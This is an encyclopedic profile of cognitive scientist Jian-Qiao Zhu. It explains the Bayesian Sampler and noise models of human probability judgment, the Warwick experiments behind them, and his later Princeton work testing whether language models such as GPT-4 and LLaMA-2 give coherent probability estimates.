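# Jian-Qiao Zhu: from sampling models of human judgment to the study of large language models

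## Zhu's career, collaborators and the questions he works on

Jian-Qiao Zhu (祝劍橋) is a cognitive scientist who studies how people and computers make judgments and decisions when they cannot be certain. He is an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong, where he runs the Machine-Augmented Cognition Lab. He trained at the University of Warwick in England, where he helped develop an explanation of why people's estimates of probability break the rules of probability theory. As a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University, he began to apply the same models and experiments to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions. Zhu describes his subject as the rational and computational foundations of human and machine cognition, and he wants his lab's theories to explain, and eventually to shape, how both people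 and machines behave.

### Degrees and posts

According to the University of Hong Kong, Zhu earned a BA in economics from the University of Nottingham in 2014, followed by an MSc in behavioural economics in 2015 and a PhD in psychology in 2019, both from Warwick.

Zhu's doctoral thesis is very probably *The sampling brain*, because its argument matches that of *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020), published soon afterwards. In both, the brain tackles hard questions by drawing samples, which are remembered or imagined instances, and the way it corrects for the uncertainty of those samples has detectable effects on people's probability estimates. Adam Sanborn, a psychologist, and Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, are the most likely supervisors because they also wrote a conference paper with him in 2018.

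After his doctorate, Zhu stayed at Warwick for a time, though his job title is unclear. He was a co-investigator, from the psychology department, on Rebuilding Macroeconomics' *Macroeconomic Implications of the Sampling Brain*, a project that Chater led and that the team wrote about in February 2021. They wanted to know whether some of the odd statistics of financial markets might originate in individual minds. In their first experiment, participants saw a circle on a screen and then held down the space bar for as long as they thought it had been shown, repeating this hundreds of times. Although nobody mentioned markets, the successive estimates had heavy tails (occasional changes far larger than usual) and volatility clustering (large changes bunched together), two well-known features of price series. Both features appeared again when participants forecast a series of prices, and when small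 groups forecast a price that was itself the average of their forecasts. Although this falls well short of showing that markets are unstable because minds are, it shows that such statistics can arise without a market.

His university biography doesn't date his moves to Princeton and Hong Kong, so the dates have to be inferred from his papers. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023), which *Psychological Review* put online in June 2023, lists him at both Warwick's psychology department and Princeton's computer science department, with Princeton as his address for letters. He had therefore moved to Princeton by then, probably no earlier than 2021. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still placed him there in March 2025, but authors often keep the address at which they did the work, so he may already have left. By February 2026 he had a paper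 out with a research assistant from the Hong Kong lab who had finished a master's degree only the year before. He most likely moved to Hong Kong in 2025.

### Warwick and Princeton

Two research groups shaped this work, and they approach the same problem from different starting points. Both rely on Bayesian models, which treat the mind as assigning probabilities to possibilities and revising them as evidence comes in.

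At Warwick, Zhu worked on SAMPLING, a project funded by the European Research Council. It grew out of Sanborn and Chater's 2016 proposal that a brain could behave in a Bayesian way without representing or calculating probabilities, so long as it could draw samples. The team set out to find which sampling algorithm the brain uses by comparing the answers people generate over time with the output of algorithms from computer science and statistics. They hoped to use that algorithm to reproduce the classic errors of probabilistic reasoning. They also planned to apply it to group decisions, errors in financial decision-making, and ways for human and artificial experts to work together.

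The last reporting period ended in September 2024. In *Searching for the Approximation Method used to Perform rationaL inference by INdividuals and Groups*, on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the team concluded that the brain's algorithm likely has "multiple chains and momentum", meaning that several searches run side by side and each tends to continue in its current direction. The team's "likely" is sensible, because the project began from the complaint that researchers had invoked different algorithms for different biases and that the existing data were not enough to distinguish between them.

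Tom Griffiths's Computational Cognitive Science Lab at Princeton starts from the problems a mind has to solve and compares human cognition with optimal, or "rational", solutions to them. A researcher first states the problem (say, working out from a few observations which of two things causes the other), then derives what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same information, and finally runs an experiment to see how close people come. The ways people differ from the ideal reasoner are as informative as the ways they match it. Griffiths traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limits of time, computing power and communication, and his lab treats good thinking as the best use of limited resources.

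This approach is compatible with the Warwick one, since drawing a few samples is one way for a limited mind to approximate an ideal answer. The two groups also overlap, as Sanborn is among the alumni and affiliates of the Computational Cognitive Science Lab. Princeton added two ideas that matter for Zhu's later work. The first is iterated learning, in which each learner's data come from the previous learner's answers, so the chain gradually reveals the learners' initial assumptions. The second is that Bayesian models built for people can also help make sense of LLMs, a view that Griffiths, Zhu, Erin Grant and Tom McCoy set out in a 2024 article.

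### Who worked with him on what

Sanborn and Chater co-wrote nearly all of the Warwick papers. Jake Spicer worked with Zhu on how people forecast a changing series, and on how an earlier comparison shifts a later estimate toward or away from it. Zhu and Joakim Sundh studied how the average of a person's repeated probability judgments relates to their spread. Pablo León-Villagrá worked with Zhu on the structure of mental "noise", the variation in a person's answers from one trial to the next. Sundh and Philip Newall were on the team that asked poker novices and experts for probabilities to test whether more consistent people are also more often right.

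Haijiang Yan has written papers with researchers at both universities. He wrote with Sanborn on combining process models of thought with models that learn from data, and the Computational Cognitive Science Lab's *Publications* include several papers by Zhu, Yan and Griffiths. Most of these examine the internal workings of LLMs or test them with methods from psychology. One recovers a model's mental representations with a sampling algorithm, another extracts event probabilities from a model's internal activations, and a third changes a model's risk preferences. Yan also co-wrote the study of whether a language model trained on arithmetic can predict human choices.

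In other collaborations at Princeton, Zhu studied people. Joshua Peterson and the economist Benjamin Enke worked with Zhu and Griffiths on predicting how people play strategic games. Zhu and Griffiths also examined decisions about existential risks with the philosopher Adam Elga, and reported that people make them badly. Zhu's new collaborators since the move to Hong Kong are Siyu Yan, the research assistant mentioned above, and Lusha Zhu. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured 20 LLMs' priors about how trustworthy others are.

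### A hundred days of English weather

Nearly all of this work depends on a few ideas from probability theory. In the Warwick experiments, for example, participants answered questions such as how likely the weather is to be cold and rainy on a random day in England. The number a person gives is a *probability judgment*.

Suppose that a hundred English days turn out as follows (the figures are invented). Thirty are cold and rainy, 10 are cold and dry, 20 are rainy but mild, and 40 are neither cold nor rainy. Then 40 days are cold, 50 are rainy, and 60 are cold or rainy or both. Adding the cold days to the rainy days gives 90, which counts the 30 cold and rainy days twice. Subtracting those 30 once gives 60, the number of days that were at least one of the two. The same bookkeeping works for any events A and B:

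P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

This is a *probabilistic identity*, a combination of several probability judgments, some added and others subtracted, that must equal zero if the judgments are coherent. Judgments are *coherent* if they agree with one another under the rules of probability theory and *accurate* if they agree with the facts, so they can be coherent without being accurate.

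A visitor from a hot desert might put cold at 5%, rainy at 4%, both at 1% and either at 8%. The total is zero, so these judgments pass the test, even though they are very inaccurate for England. A local might say 42%, 51%, 28% and 58%. Each answer is within two points of the truth, but the total is 7.

A zero does not prove that the answers are coherent, either. Someone who answers 40, 50, 45 and 45 also gets zero, but has judged days that are both cold and rainy to be more common than cold days, which is impossible. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

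Some kinds of error cancel out. A cautious person might know the true figures but move every answer halfway toward 50%. Cold becomes 45, rainy stays at 50, both becomes 40 and either becomes 55. The total, 45 + 50 − 40 − 55, is still zero because two terms are added and two subtracted. The same caution does show up in a different identity. Cold days are either rainy or dry, so P(cold and rainy) + P(cold and dry) − P(cold) should also be zero, but the cautious person answers 40, 30 and 45, which gives a total of 25.

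The usual argument against incoherent beliefs is that they leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose the cautious person trades bets at prices equal to his judgments. He pays 40p for a ticket worth £1 if the day is cold and rainy, pays 30p for one worth £1 if it is cold and dry, and charges someone 45p for a ticket worth £1 if it is cold. He has spent 70p and received 45p. On a cold day, one of his tickets wins £1, which he owes to the person who bought the ticket from him. On any other day, all three tickets are worthless, and either way he has lost 25p.

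People's judgments come close to this pattern. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts devised a set of identities to test human judgment, and Zhu and colleagues summarise the results. The four-term identity averaged about zero across many pairs of events, though particular pairs deviated from zero in predictable ways. Several other identities, including some with more terms added than subtracted, reliably differed from zero. The choice of identity therefore matters a good deal, since a person or language model may pass one and fail another.

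The remaining ideas concern change of mind. A *prior* is the set of probabilities assigned to the possibilities before the evidence at hand is considered. Before looking out of the window, someone who knows the hundred days should put rain at 50%. Then she steps outside and finds that it is cold. *Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising the prior in the light of such evidence:

P(rainy, given cold) = P(cold, given rainy) × P(rainy) / P(cold)

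Of the 50 rainy days, 30 were cold, so the first term on the right is 0.6. This gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75, so she should now put the chance of rain at 75%. Counting gives the same answer, since 30 of the 40 cold days were rainy. A prior can also be about how often something happens. A newcomer to England could have one about how often it rains there, and revise it with each day's weather. The Warwick models use this second kind of prior.

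### The puzzle

One part of the background to Zhu's early work is the success of Bayesian models. Zhu and colleagues list successes in perception, language processing, categorisation, intuitive physics, motor control and social reasoning. For example, someone who makes out a mumbled word over a bad phone line seems to instantly combine the sound with a sense of which words were likely beforehand, much as the rule above prescribes.

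By contrast, when people are asked for a probability outright, their answers can violate the rules of probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work on mental shortcuts shaped this field, asked participants how many words in four pages of a novel would be seven letters long and end in *-ing*, and how many would be seven letters long with *n* in the sixth place. Participants gave a higher estimate for the *-ing* words, which come to mind more easily, even though every such word also has *n* in the sixth place.

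Both findings could hold if they concern different mental systems, since a visual system that handles uncertainty well need not pass its results to the part of the mind that answers questionnaires. That may be partly true, but it does not predict which errors people will make. It also fits badly with research that treats explicit reasoning and argument as probabilistic too, which means the division cannot simply be between seeing and thinking. Probability judgments also seem to be the most basic ingredient of any Bayesian model, so it is odd for people to be bad at them but good at the inferences that depend on them.

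The Warwick group's answer starts from the idea that people judge probabilities by drawing on a few remembered or imagined days instead of calculating. Such judgments would follow the laws of probability exactly only if the number of samples were infinite. But sampling alone doesn't explain people's errors. If people simply reported the share of cold days among those that came to mind, some answers would be too high and others too low by chance. Over many answers, the errors would cancel out and every identity would average zero. People's actual errors consistently lean in the same direction, and a sampling theory has to explain why.

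## How people turn a few mental samples into probabilities: the Warwick work

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which psychologists call *conservatism*. In 2020, Zhu and colleagues proposed that this happens because people sensibly correct for having only a few mental samples. Proportions in a small sample are unreliable, and the *Bayesian Sampler* is a model of how people might adjust them toward the middle of the scale.

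### One throw at a coconut

In the model, a person draws N mental samples, counts the S samples in which the event happens, combines that count with a prior, and reports the average of the result. The prior describes which probabilities the person expects to meet in general, whatever the question. Zhu and colleagues use a Beta distribution, Beta(β, β), a symmetric curve over the values from 0 to 1. If β is 1, the curve is flat and every probability is equally likely. If β is below 1, the curve is U-shaped, so most events are nearly certain or nearly impossible. In either case, the arithmetic amounts to adding β imaginary samples in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't:

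reported probability = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

Their example is the coconut shy, a fairground game in which players throw balls to knock coconuts off sticks. Suppose someone recalls a single throw, which hit the coconut and knocked it off. The raw proportions are 1 for "hit", 1 for "hit and knocked off" and 0 for "hit and not knocked off". With β = 1, the answers become 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

Every hit either knocks the coconut off or doesn't, so the second and third answers should add up to the first. The raw proportions add up correctly, but the adjusted ones don't, since 2/3 + 1/3 is 1. The adjusted answers are still more reasonable, because one good throw is poor evidence that a player never misses.

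If all true probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, the average squared error is 1/(6N) for the raw proportion and 1/(6(N + 2)) for the adjusted answer with β = 1. The adjustment cuts the error from 1/6 to 1/18 with one sample, but only from 1/60 to 1/72 with ten. It would increase the error if almost every event were either certain or impossible.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the loss of coherence does little harm. People draw fresh samples for each question, so even their raw proportions would seldom be consistent with each other on any one occasion. Still, the model is not fully rational. A person with a flat prior for "hit and knocked off" and another for "hit and not knocked off" cannot consistently have a flat prior for "hit" as well. A more elaborate prior, the Dirichlet, would remove the inconsistency with little extra arithmetic, but it would also predict that people's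 answers are coherent on average, which they are not. Zhu and colleagues speculate that a single all-purpose prior is more robust because everyday events have fuzzy boundaries, but their experiments don't test this.

Over many judgments of an event A, the model gives a simple average:

average judgment = (1 − 2d) × P(A) + d, where d = β / (N + 2β)

A larger d pulls answers more strongly toward 50%. The cautious person in the weather example, who moved every answer halfway toward 50%, had a d of 0.25. Someone who draws two samples and has a flat prior gives the same answers on average.

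To explain the conjunction fallacy, the model also has to assume that in a fixed time people may draw fewer samples for "cold and rainy" than for "cold", because they have to check two things about each remembered day. With fewer samples, their estimates are pulled more strongly toward 50%. In the invented hundred days, 40 were cold and 30 were cold and rainy. With a flat prior, someone who draws ten samples for "cold" will answer 42% on average. If he draws only one for "cold and rainy", he will average 43%, and the rarer event will seem more likely. The model predicts fewer fallacies when the true probabilities are further apart, and experiments have found cases where people commit the fallacy less often than chance.

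### The same averages from a faulty memory

Costello and Watts had already explained conservatism without any prior. In their model, *probability theory plus noise* (PT+N), which they set out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), people do report raw proportions, but they misread some of the instances they recall. Each rainy day has a probability d of counting as dry, and each dry day has the same probability of counting as rainy. The share of days that a person reads as rainy is therefore, on average,

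(1 − d) × P(rainy) + d × (1 − P(rainy)) = (1 − 2d) × P(rainy) + d

This is the same average the Bayesian Sampler gives, except that d is now the rate of misreading. Costello and Watts had shown this match for a flat prior, and Zhu and colleagues extended it to every β. The cautious person could be drawing two samples and hedging, or drawing any number and misreading a quarter of them.

Both models also explain why some identities hold and others fail. Each judgment includes an extra d. These extras cancel out in the four-term identity but leave a total of about d in an identity that adds one more term than it subtracts, which is why the cautious person's total is 25. In *Surprisingly Rational*, four identities of this kind had averages between 22.5 and 26.5 on a 100-point scale, though the scores varied widely.

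The models differ in how they handle conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that the day is cold. In PT+N, a person recalls days of all kinds, counts those he reads as both cold and rainy, and divides by the number he reads as cold. Misreading affects both counts. In the Bayesian Sampler, he imagines only cold days and judges the chance of rain among them as he would judge any other probability. Zhu and colleagues think this is more efficient, because most of the days a person could recall would be irrelevant. In the invented hundred days, 75% of the cold days are rainy. With d at 0.25, the Bayesian Sampler gives an average estimate of 62.5% and PT+N about 56%.

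PT+N therefore predicts that average judgments will obey this rule of probability exactly, however bad the memory: P(rainy, given cold) × P(cold) = P(cold, given rainy) × P(rainy). Under the Bayesian Sampler, the two sides can differ. For the hundred days, though, they would differ by less than one percentage point, so the choice of events matters a good deal in telling the two models apart.

### Icy and frosty, normal and typical

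The models are easiest to tell apart using events that nearly always occur together. For four identities that involve conditional probabilities, the Bayesian Sampler predicts totals above zero if both events are rare and below zero if both are common, while PT+N predicts zero in both cases. Zhu and colleagues chose "icy" and "frosty" as the rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as the common one. They asked 59 Warwick participants 40 questions about English weather, repeating each question three times in total. Seven of the eight totals differed from zero, all in the direction the Bayesian Sampler predicts.

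They then fitted the models to each participant's average answers. The Bayesian Sampler fitted best for 40 of the 59 participants, PT+N for 18 and raw proportions for one. However, the words are near-synonyms, so "normal or typical" may sound like one description said twice. Without the "or" questions, the Bayesian Sampler still fitted best for 63% of participants.

The other experiment, which they had run first, used the less closely related pairs "cold" and "rainy", and "windy" and "cloudy". The Bayesian Sampler fitted the averages best for 52 of 84 participants, and PT+N for the other 32. The four identities were near zero, as PT+N predicts, but the Bayesian Sampler's predictions for such pairs are so close to zero that the result does not help distinguish the two models.

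The individual answers supported the Bayesian Sampler less clearly. Zhu and colleagues compared the distribution of each person's answers with the distribution each model predicts, measuring how much one would have to be reshaped to match the other. When they allowed at most 17 samples per judgment, the Bayesian Sampler fitted better in both experiments. With higher limits, there was no clear winner in the first experiment, while in the second PT+N was the better fit for significantly more people once the limit reached 24. Rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 may partly explain this, because PT+N can use a large sample to produce steady answers that are still biased, which the Bayesian Sampler cannot do.

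Even the evidence from averages is weaker than it looks. If PT+N handled conditional probabilities as the Bayesian Sampler does, but still assumed that people sometimes misread their samples, the two models would predict the same average for every question in these experiments. The data therefore count against Costello and Watts's account of conditional probability more than against the assumption of misreading.

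### What the spread of repeated answers adds

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) found a way around this problem. When a person answers the same question several times, the answers vary because each rests on a new sample. They vary most for events near 50% and least for events near 0 or 100%, so a plot of variance against the mean forms an upside-down U. Both models predict this curve, which Zhu later looked for in language models. Most older theories instead add random error of a constant size to a fixed answer, which gives a flat line.

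The models differ at the ends of the curve. Consider an event that a person's mental samples never contain. Under PT+N, he misreads a few samples as containing it, and by a different number each time, so both the mean and the variance of his answers rise above zero. Under the Bayesian Sampler, he counts zero every time and reports the same β / (N + 2β) every time. His mean moves up from zero while his variance stays there. For any event, with m as the mean of a person's answers, the two predictions are:

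PT+N: variance = m(1 − m) / N

Bayesian Sampler: variance = m(1 − m) / N − d(1 − d) / N

A straight line fitted to the variance against m(1 − m) should thus have a slope of 1/N under both models. Its intercept should be zero under PT+N and negative under the Bayesian Sampler. Typing errors and misunderstandings add variance, so they would tend to hide a negative intercept rather than create one.

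Sundh and colleagues applied the test to the two 2020 experiments and two new ones, one of them about future events such as an early British general election. The intercept was negative in all four. From the slopes, they estimated about three to seven samples per judgment, far fewer than in the earlier fits. Simulations showed that the earlier method tended to overestimate the number. The estimates of β, from 0.24 to 0.35, implied a U-shaped prior and were close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues had obtained in 2020 from how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in British English.

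This is good evidence that people, as a group, adjust their answers after counting. The evidence is weaker for any one person, since each variance came from only three answers and a minority of participants had a significant intercept individually (21 of 59 in the first experiment and 4 of 84 in the second). People could also be misreading their samples as well as hedging, because misreading moves a person along the curve without changing its shape. A model that puts the noise on a log-odds scale can also produce a negative intercept, but only for some settings.

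### An outside comparison

Costello and Watts do not seem to have replied directly to the Bayesian Sampler. The most thorough independent test is Powell's *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* (2023), which reanalysed the data from the 2020 experiments. Powell found that the Bayesian Sampler's treatment of conditional probability was clearly better on people's average answers. The best version let β exceed 1, which gives the prior a hump in the middle.

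The noise model (PT+N) fit individual answers better than the Bayesian Sampler did. If people add a prior after counting, as the Bayesian Sampler assumes, they should never answer below d or above 1 − d. But 41% of the answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside the limits implied by Powell's estimates of d. To fit the Bayesian Sampler, he had to treat 43% and 26% of the answers as random responses unrelated to the model, compared with 11% and 4% for the noise model. People whose answers varied more also didn't show the stronger pull toward the middle that a prior would produce. Powell therefore favours a hybrid in which people misread samples, as in PT+N, but judge conditional probabilities as in the Bayesian Sampler.

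Powell had to add assumptions about rounding and stray answers, and he acknowledges that different assumptions might have changed the results. Much also depends on the size of d. Sundh and colleagues put it between 0.04 and 0.08, which would rule out only answers very close to 0 or 100%. Powell's estimates were much higher, above one third for many participants in the second experiment. The lower figures make the Bayesian Sampler easier to reconcile with individual answers, but they seem too low to explain the averages. A d of 0.05 would give a total of about 5 on the identities where Costello and Watts found about 25. Most plausibly, people do adjust for small samples, and something else, perhaps misreading, adds to the bias.

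Neither model, in its basic form, explains why the order of two questions can change the answers. A third approach borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, in which order matters, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2025) combine this approach with a step-by-step account of how people arrive at a response in *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*. An earlier abstract, *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, reports state-of-the-art results for their model on the largest set of probability judgments to date.

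### Are coherent people more accurate?

For a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian Sampler makes probability judgments more accurate but less coherent. A larger sample improves both, and people may differ in how many samples they draw, so the most accurate people are not necessarily the least coherent.

Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* with 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts from an online forum for professionals. They asked about the flop, the three cards the dealer turns face up in Texas hold'em. For example, participants estimated how many of 1,000 flops would have all three cards in one suit, exactly two in one suit, or three different suits. (The correct answers are about 52, 551 and 398.) They had a minute for each question, too little for most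 people to work out the answer. They also answered equivalent questions about coloured balls in an urn.

One of the three outcomes must happen, so the estimates should add up to 1,000. Zhu and colleagues measured incoherence as the distance from that total. Perfectly accurate answers are also coherent, so accuracy and coherence are bound to be correlated within one set of answers. The researchers therefore compared each person's coherence on one set of questions with their accuracy on another. This gave 30 correlations in each group. Of these, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and none was significantly negative.

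The experts were more coherent and more accurate than everyone else, but expertise does not explain the link between coherence and accuracy, which also appeared among the novices. Controlling for how often people had recently played barely changed it. The Bayesian Sampler reproduced the pattern in a simulation where some people drew one sample and others drew ten, and those who drew ten were far more common among the experts. Zhu and colleagues chose those proportions to match the results, and claim only that differences in sample size are enough to explain them. They suspect that these differences come from mental capacity or motivation, but they measured neither.

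The simulation also helps explain why earlier researchers missed the link. A survey of 125 economists about prostate cancer found a correlation near zero. According to the model, the true correlation in that survey would be positive but tiny, with only a 21% chance of reaching significance.

### Where the samples come from

Real recollections depend on one another, although everything so far has treated mental samples as independent, like draws from an urn. People naming as many animals as they can tend to list several pets, then several African animals, and so on. Zhu began with this problem, before the Bayesian Sampler, in a 2018 conference paper.

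*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that explore a probability distribution one step at a time. In a simple version, the algorithm proposes a small random move. If the new place is more probable, it moves there, and if the new place is a tenth as probable as the current one, it moves with a probability of one in ten. It compares only two places at a time, so it doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all the possibilities, which is often impossible in practice. But it can spend a long time around one peak of the distribution and never cross the improbable region between that peak and another.

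Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2017), in *Mental Sampling in Multimodal Representations*, proposed that the mind uses a version called Metropolis-coupled MCMC. It runs several searches at once at different "temperatures". A higher temperature flattens the landscape, so a search crosses low-probability regions more easily. At a temperature of 4, it accepts that one-in-ten move more than half the time. The searches sometimes swap places, and only the coldest one supplies the samples. It explores one patch in detail and may move to a distant one after a swap.

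They judged the algorithm by two regularities in human behaviour. The gaps between successive items that people recall follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. And when people estimate the same one-second interval hundreds of times, their errors drift as *1/f noise*, in which each error is related even to errors long before it. The exponent that describes this drift is 0 for independent errors, 2 for a pure random walk and about 1 for people. In simulations, independent sampling gave −0.01, the simple algorithm 1.64 and the coupled one 1.01. Only the coupled algorithm also produced suitable jumps across a landscape with 15 peaks. The study had no new participants, so it showed that the algorithm could produce human patterns, not that people use it. Warwick researchers later compared algorithms with new data, and *The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026)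 reports that the coupled one again did best on repeated time estimates. For people trying to produce random sequences, the best algorithm also had momentum, in line with the SAMPLING project's conclusion.

The *Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* combines this kind of search with the earlier model. Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a cloud of 24 dots that appears briefly on a screen. The viewer's mind generates a series of possible numbers, each usually close to the one before, and uses the series to answer whatever question comes next. The series can provide an estimate of the number, a range that probably contains it, or the probability that there were more than 25 dots. It can also provide a choice between "more" and "fewer", a level of confidence in that choice, and the time taken to reach it.

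Standard theories of such choices assume that the eye delivers noisy evidence, which the mind adds up until it has enough. In the simplest optimal version, correct and mistaken answers take equally long on average, but in experiments they don't. Psychologists have usually dealt with this by adding assumptions for each task. Zhu and colleagues instead attribute most of the noise to the mind's own search for answers. This lets one process cover six kinds of response that researchers had mostly modelled separately, though in their 2023 paper they aim to reproduce the general patterns in each rather than fit any one task closely. Castillo and colleagues say that the difficulty of fitting sampling models to individual people has slowed the models' adoption, and their software is meant to make fitting easier.

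## Testing whether language models give coherent probabilities: the turn at Princeton

An LLM assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. It is not explicitly trained to follow Bayes' rule, so it is not obvious why a Bayesian theory of human judgment should apply to these probabilities. The Princeton group argued that a Bayesian model describes the problem a system faces and the ideal solution, while a neural network is a mechanism that may approximate that solution. Both descriptions can be right, just as aerodynamics and the anatomy of feathers both help explain how birds fly. LLMs, like people, are also hard to inspect from the inside, and psychologists are used to inferring people's assumptions from their answers. For example, GPT-4 counted letters more accurately when the right answer was 30 than when it was 29. The number 30 is over four times as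 common as 29 in ordinary text, so this looks like the influence of a prior.

The mathematical part of the argument concerns *exchangeable* sequences, in which order carries no information. For example, a network could be trained on many lists of rainy and dry days, each from a different place, with the days shuffled. De Finetti's theorem shows that such data behave as if each place had a fixed, hidden rate of rain. The best prediction for the next day is an average of the possible rates, weighted by their probability given the days so far. If all rates are equally common and seven of the first ten days on a list are rainy, the best prediction is a (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 67%, chance of rain. The Bayesian Sampler gives the same answer for seven samples out of ten with a flat prior. Any network that predicts these lists well must come close to this figure, however it works internally.

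Real text is not exchangeable, but shuffling an article's words does little to hide its topic. In *Deep de Finetti* (2023), Zhang, McCoy, Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for representations of topics inside language models. They generated 10,000 artificial documents from five topics, trained a small network to predict the words, and fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activations. In the easiest version, the classifier identified a document's main topic 83% of the time, compared with 87% for a Bayesian topic model designed for the task. On Wikipedia articles with 20 topics, accuracy was 88.5% for the best of the existing LLMs they tested and 58% for an untrained network.

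These activations clearly contain much of what a Bayesian would infer. It is less clear whether the network computes this by anything like Bayesian inference, since a simpler system that looked up each word separately scored 86% on the artificial documents. However, the classifier did poorly on documents from topics the network had not trained on, so the network had learned more than a separate code for each word.

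### Four models and the weather of 2025

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave LLMs the test that Costello and Watts had devised for people. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

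The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs described the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and twelve were broadly political, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. For each pair, the models estimated six probabilities: each event, both, either, and each without the other. Zhu and Griffiths asked each question separately and told the models to reply with only a number. A setting called *temperature* controls how a model chooses its words. At 0 it always picks the most probable word, and at 1 it picks each word with the probability it has learned for it. Zhu and Griffiths used both settings and asked every question five times at temperature 1.

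As with people, the more an identity's added terms outnumbered its subtracted ones, the further all four models' totals were from zero, and the variance of their repeated answers followed an inverted U. Within each family, the larger model's totals were closer to zero and its answers varied less, but no model was fully coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that other researchers have since found the same trend with size for other rules of logic and probability.

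The Bayesian Sampler predicts how large the deviations should be, because each surplus term adds the constant d = β / (N + 2β) to the total. Consider this identity:

P(cold) + P(rainy and not cold) − P(cold or rainy) = 0

In the invented hundred days, 40% are cold, 20% are rainy and mild, and 60% are cold or rainy. The first two figures minus the third should give zero, but with N = 10 and β = 1 the average answers give 5/12 + 3/12 − 7/12 = 1/12, or 0.083. The cold or rainy days can also be split into three groups: cold and dry, rainy and mild, and both cold and rainy. Adding these groups and subtracting "cold or rainy" should also give zero, but the average answers give 2/12 + 3/12 + 4/12 − 7/12 = 2/12, or 0.167. This total is twice as large because it has two more added terms than subtracted ones, while the first has only one more. With no samples, every answer is 0.5 and the two totals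 rise to 0.5 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths treat as the limits of incoherence.

But a respondent who ignores the questions can produce the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who always answers 0.5 also has totals that grow with the number of surplus terms. The same is true of any other fixed answer, and always answering 8.3% would match the ten-sample predictions exactly. The repeated answers rule this out because they vary, which a fixed answer would not.

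These two patterns don't rule out many other explanations. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so answers that average close to either end have little room to vary, and many processes would give a rough inverted U. PT+N, the misreading model, also predicts both patterns. Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data do not distinguish it from the Bayesian Sampler, and they asked no questions about conditional probabilities, where the two models differ most. They therefore base their preference for the Bayesian Sampler on a theoretical argument about how LLMs produce answers.

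### From the next word to the prior

The argument treats the number in the model's reply as the next word after the question. If θ is the underlying probability of the event, de Finetti's theorem allows the following:

P(answer, given question) = ∫ P(answer, given θ) × p(θ, given question) dθ

Zhu and Griffiths then assume that the model's answer equals θ, so the most probable answer is the most probable value of θ. Finally, they replace the most probable value with the mean, which is what a person reports in the Bayesian Sampler. They present the result as a possible link, and each step has a weakness.

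The theorem requires exchangeability, but the identities depend on distinguishing "cold and not rainy" from "rainy and not cold", which contain the same words in a different order. Zhu and Griffiths concede that the assumption may fail word by word, but suggest that it can still serve as an approximation at the level of meaning. This is plausible for topics but less so for questions whose logic depends on word order. LLMs can also depart from the theory when the data are exchangeable. If a Bayesian imagines further data by drawing from his own predictions, his beliefs should not change on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments by Falck and colleagues in which LLMs broke this rule on simple artificial data.

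*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that are incoherent. Incoherent answers alone therefore cannot show whether the fault lies in what a model represents or in how it turns that into a number. Zhu later explored the second possibility.

The pull toward 50% comes entirely from using the mean of θ instead of its most probable value. With a flat prior and S samples out of N, the most probable value is S/N, the raw proportion, so a model that always gave its most probable answer would show no pull toward 50%, and its identities would average zero. With the U-shaped prior that best fits people, the totals would mostly be negative. The argument works better at temperature 1, because answers drawn at random from the distribution of θ average out to its mean without any approximation, but incoherence at temperature 0 would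 need another explanation.

### Newer models, together and apart

The models that Zhu and Griffiths tested had to answer immediately, whereas many newer ones write out their reasoning first, which gives them a chance to calculate. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 78 questions about the 2020 US presidential election that Huang and colleagues had already asked people. GPT-5 answered as each of 553 participants in turn, given their age, gender, education and home state. People judged a conjunction more likely than one of its parts 58.5% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5. The probabilities of Trump and Biden winning a given state should add up to 100%, but people's totals were off by 25 percentage points on average, while GPT-5's were off by almost nothing.

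That last comparison is a weak test of the Bayesian Sampler, which also predicts that the probabilities of an event and its opposite will total 100% on average. The four possible results in a pair of states are a better test. With ten samples and a flat prior, the Bayesian Sampler predicts that their probabilities will total about 117%. GPT-5's total was only about 0.1 percentage points away from 100%, so there is almost no sign of a constant added to each answer.

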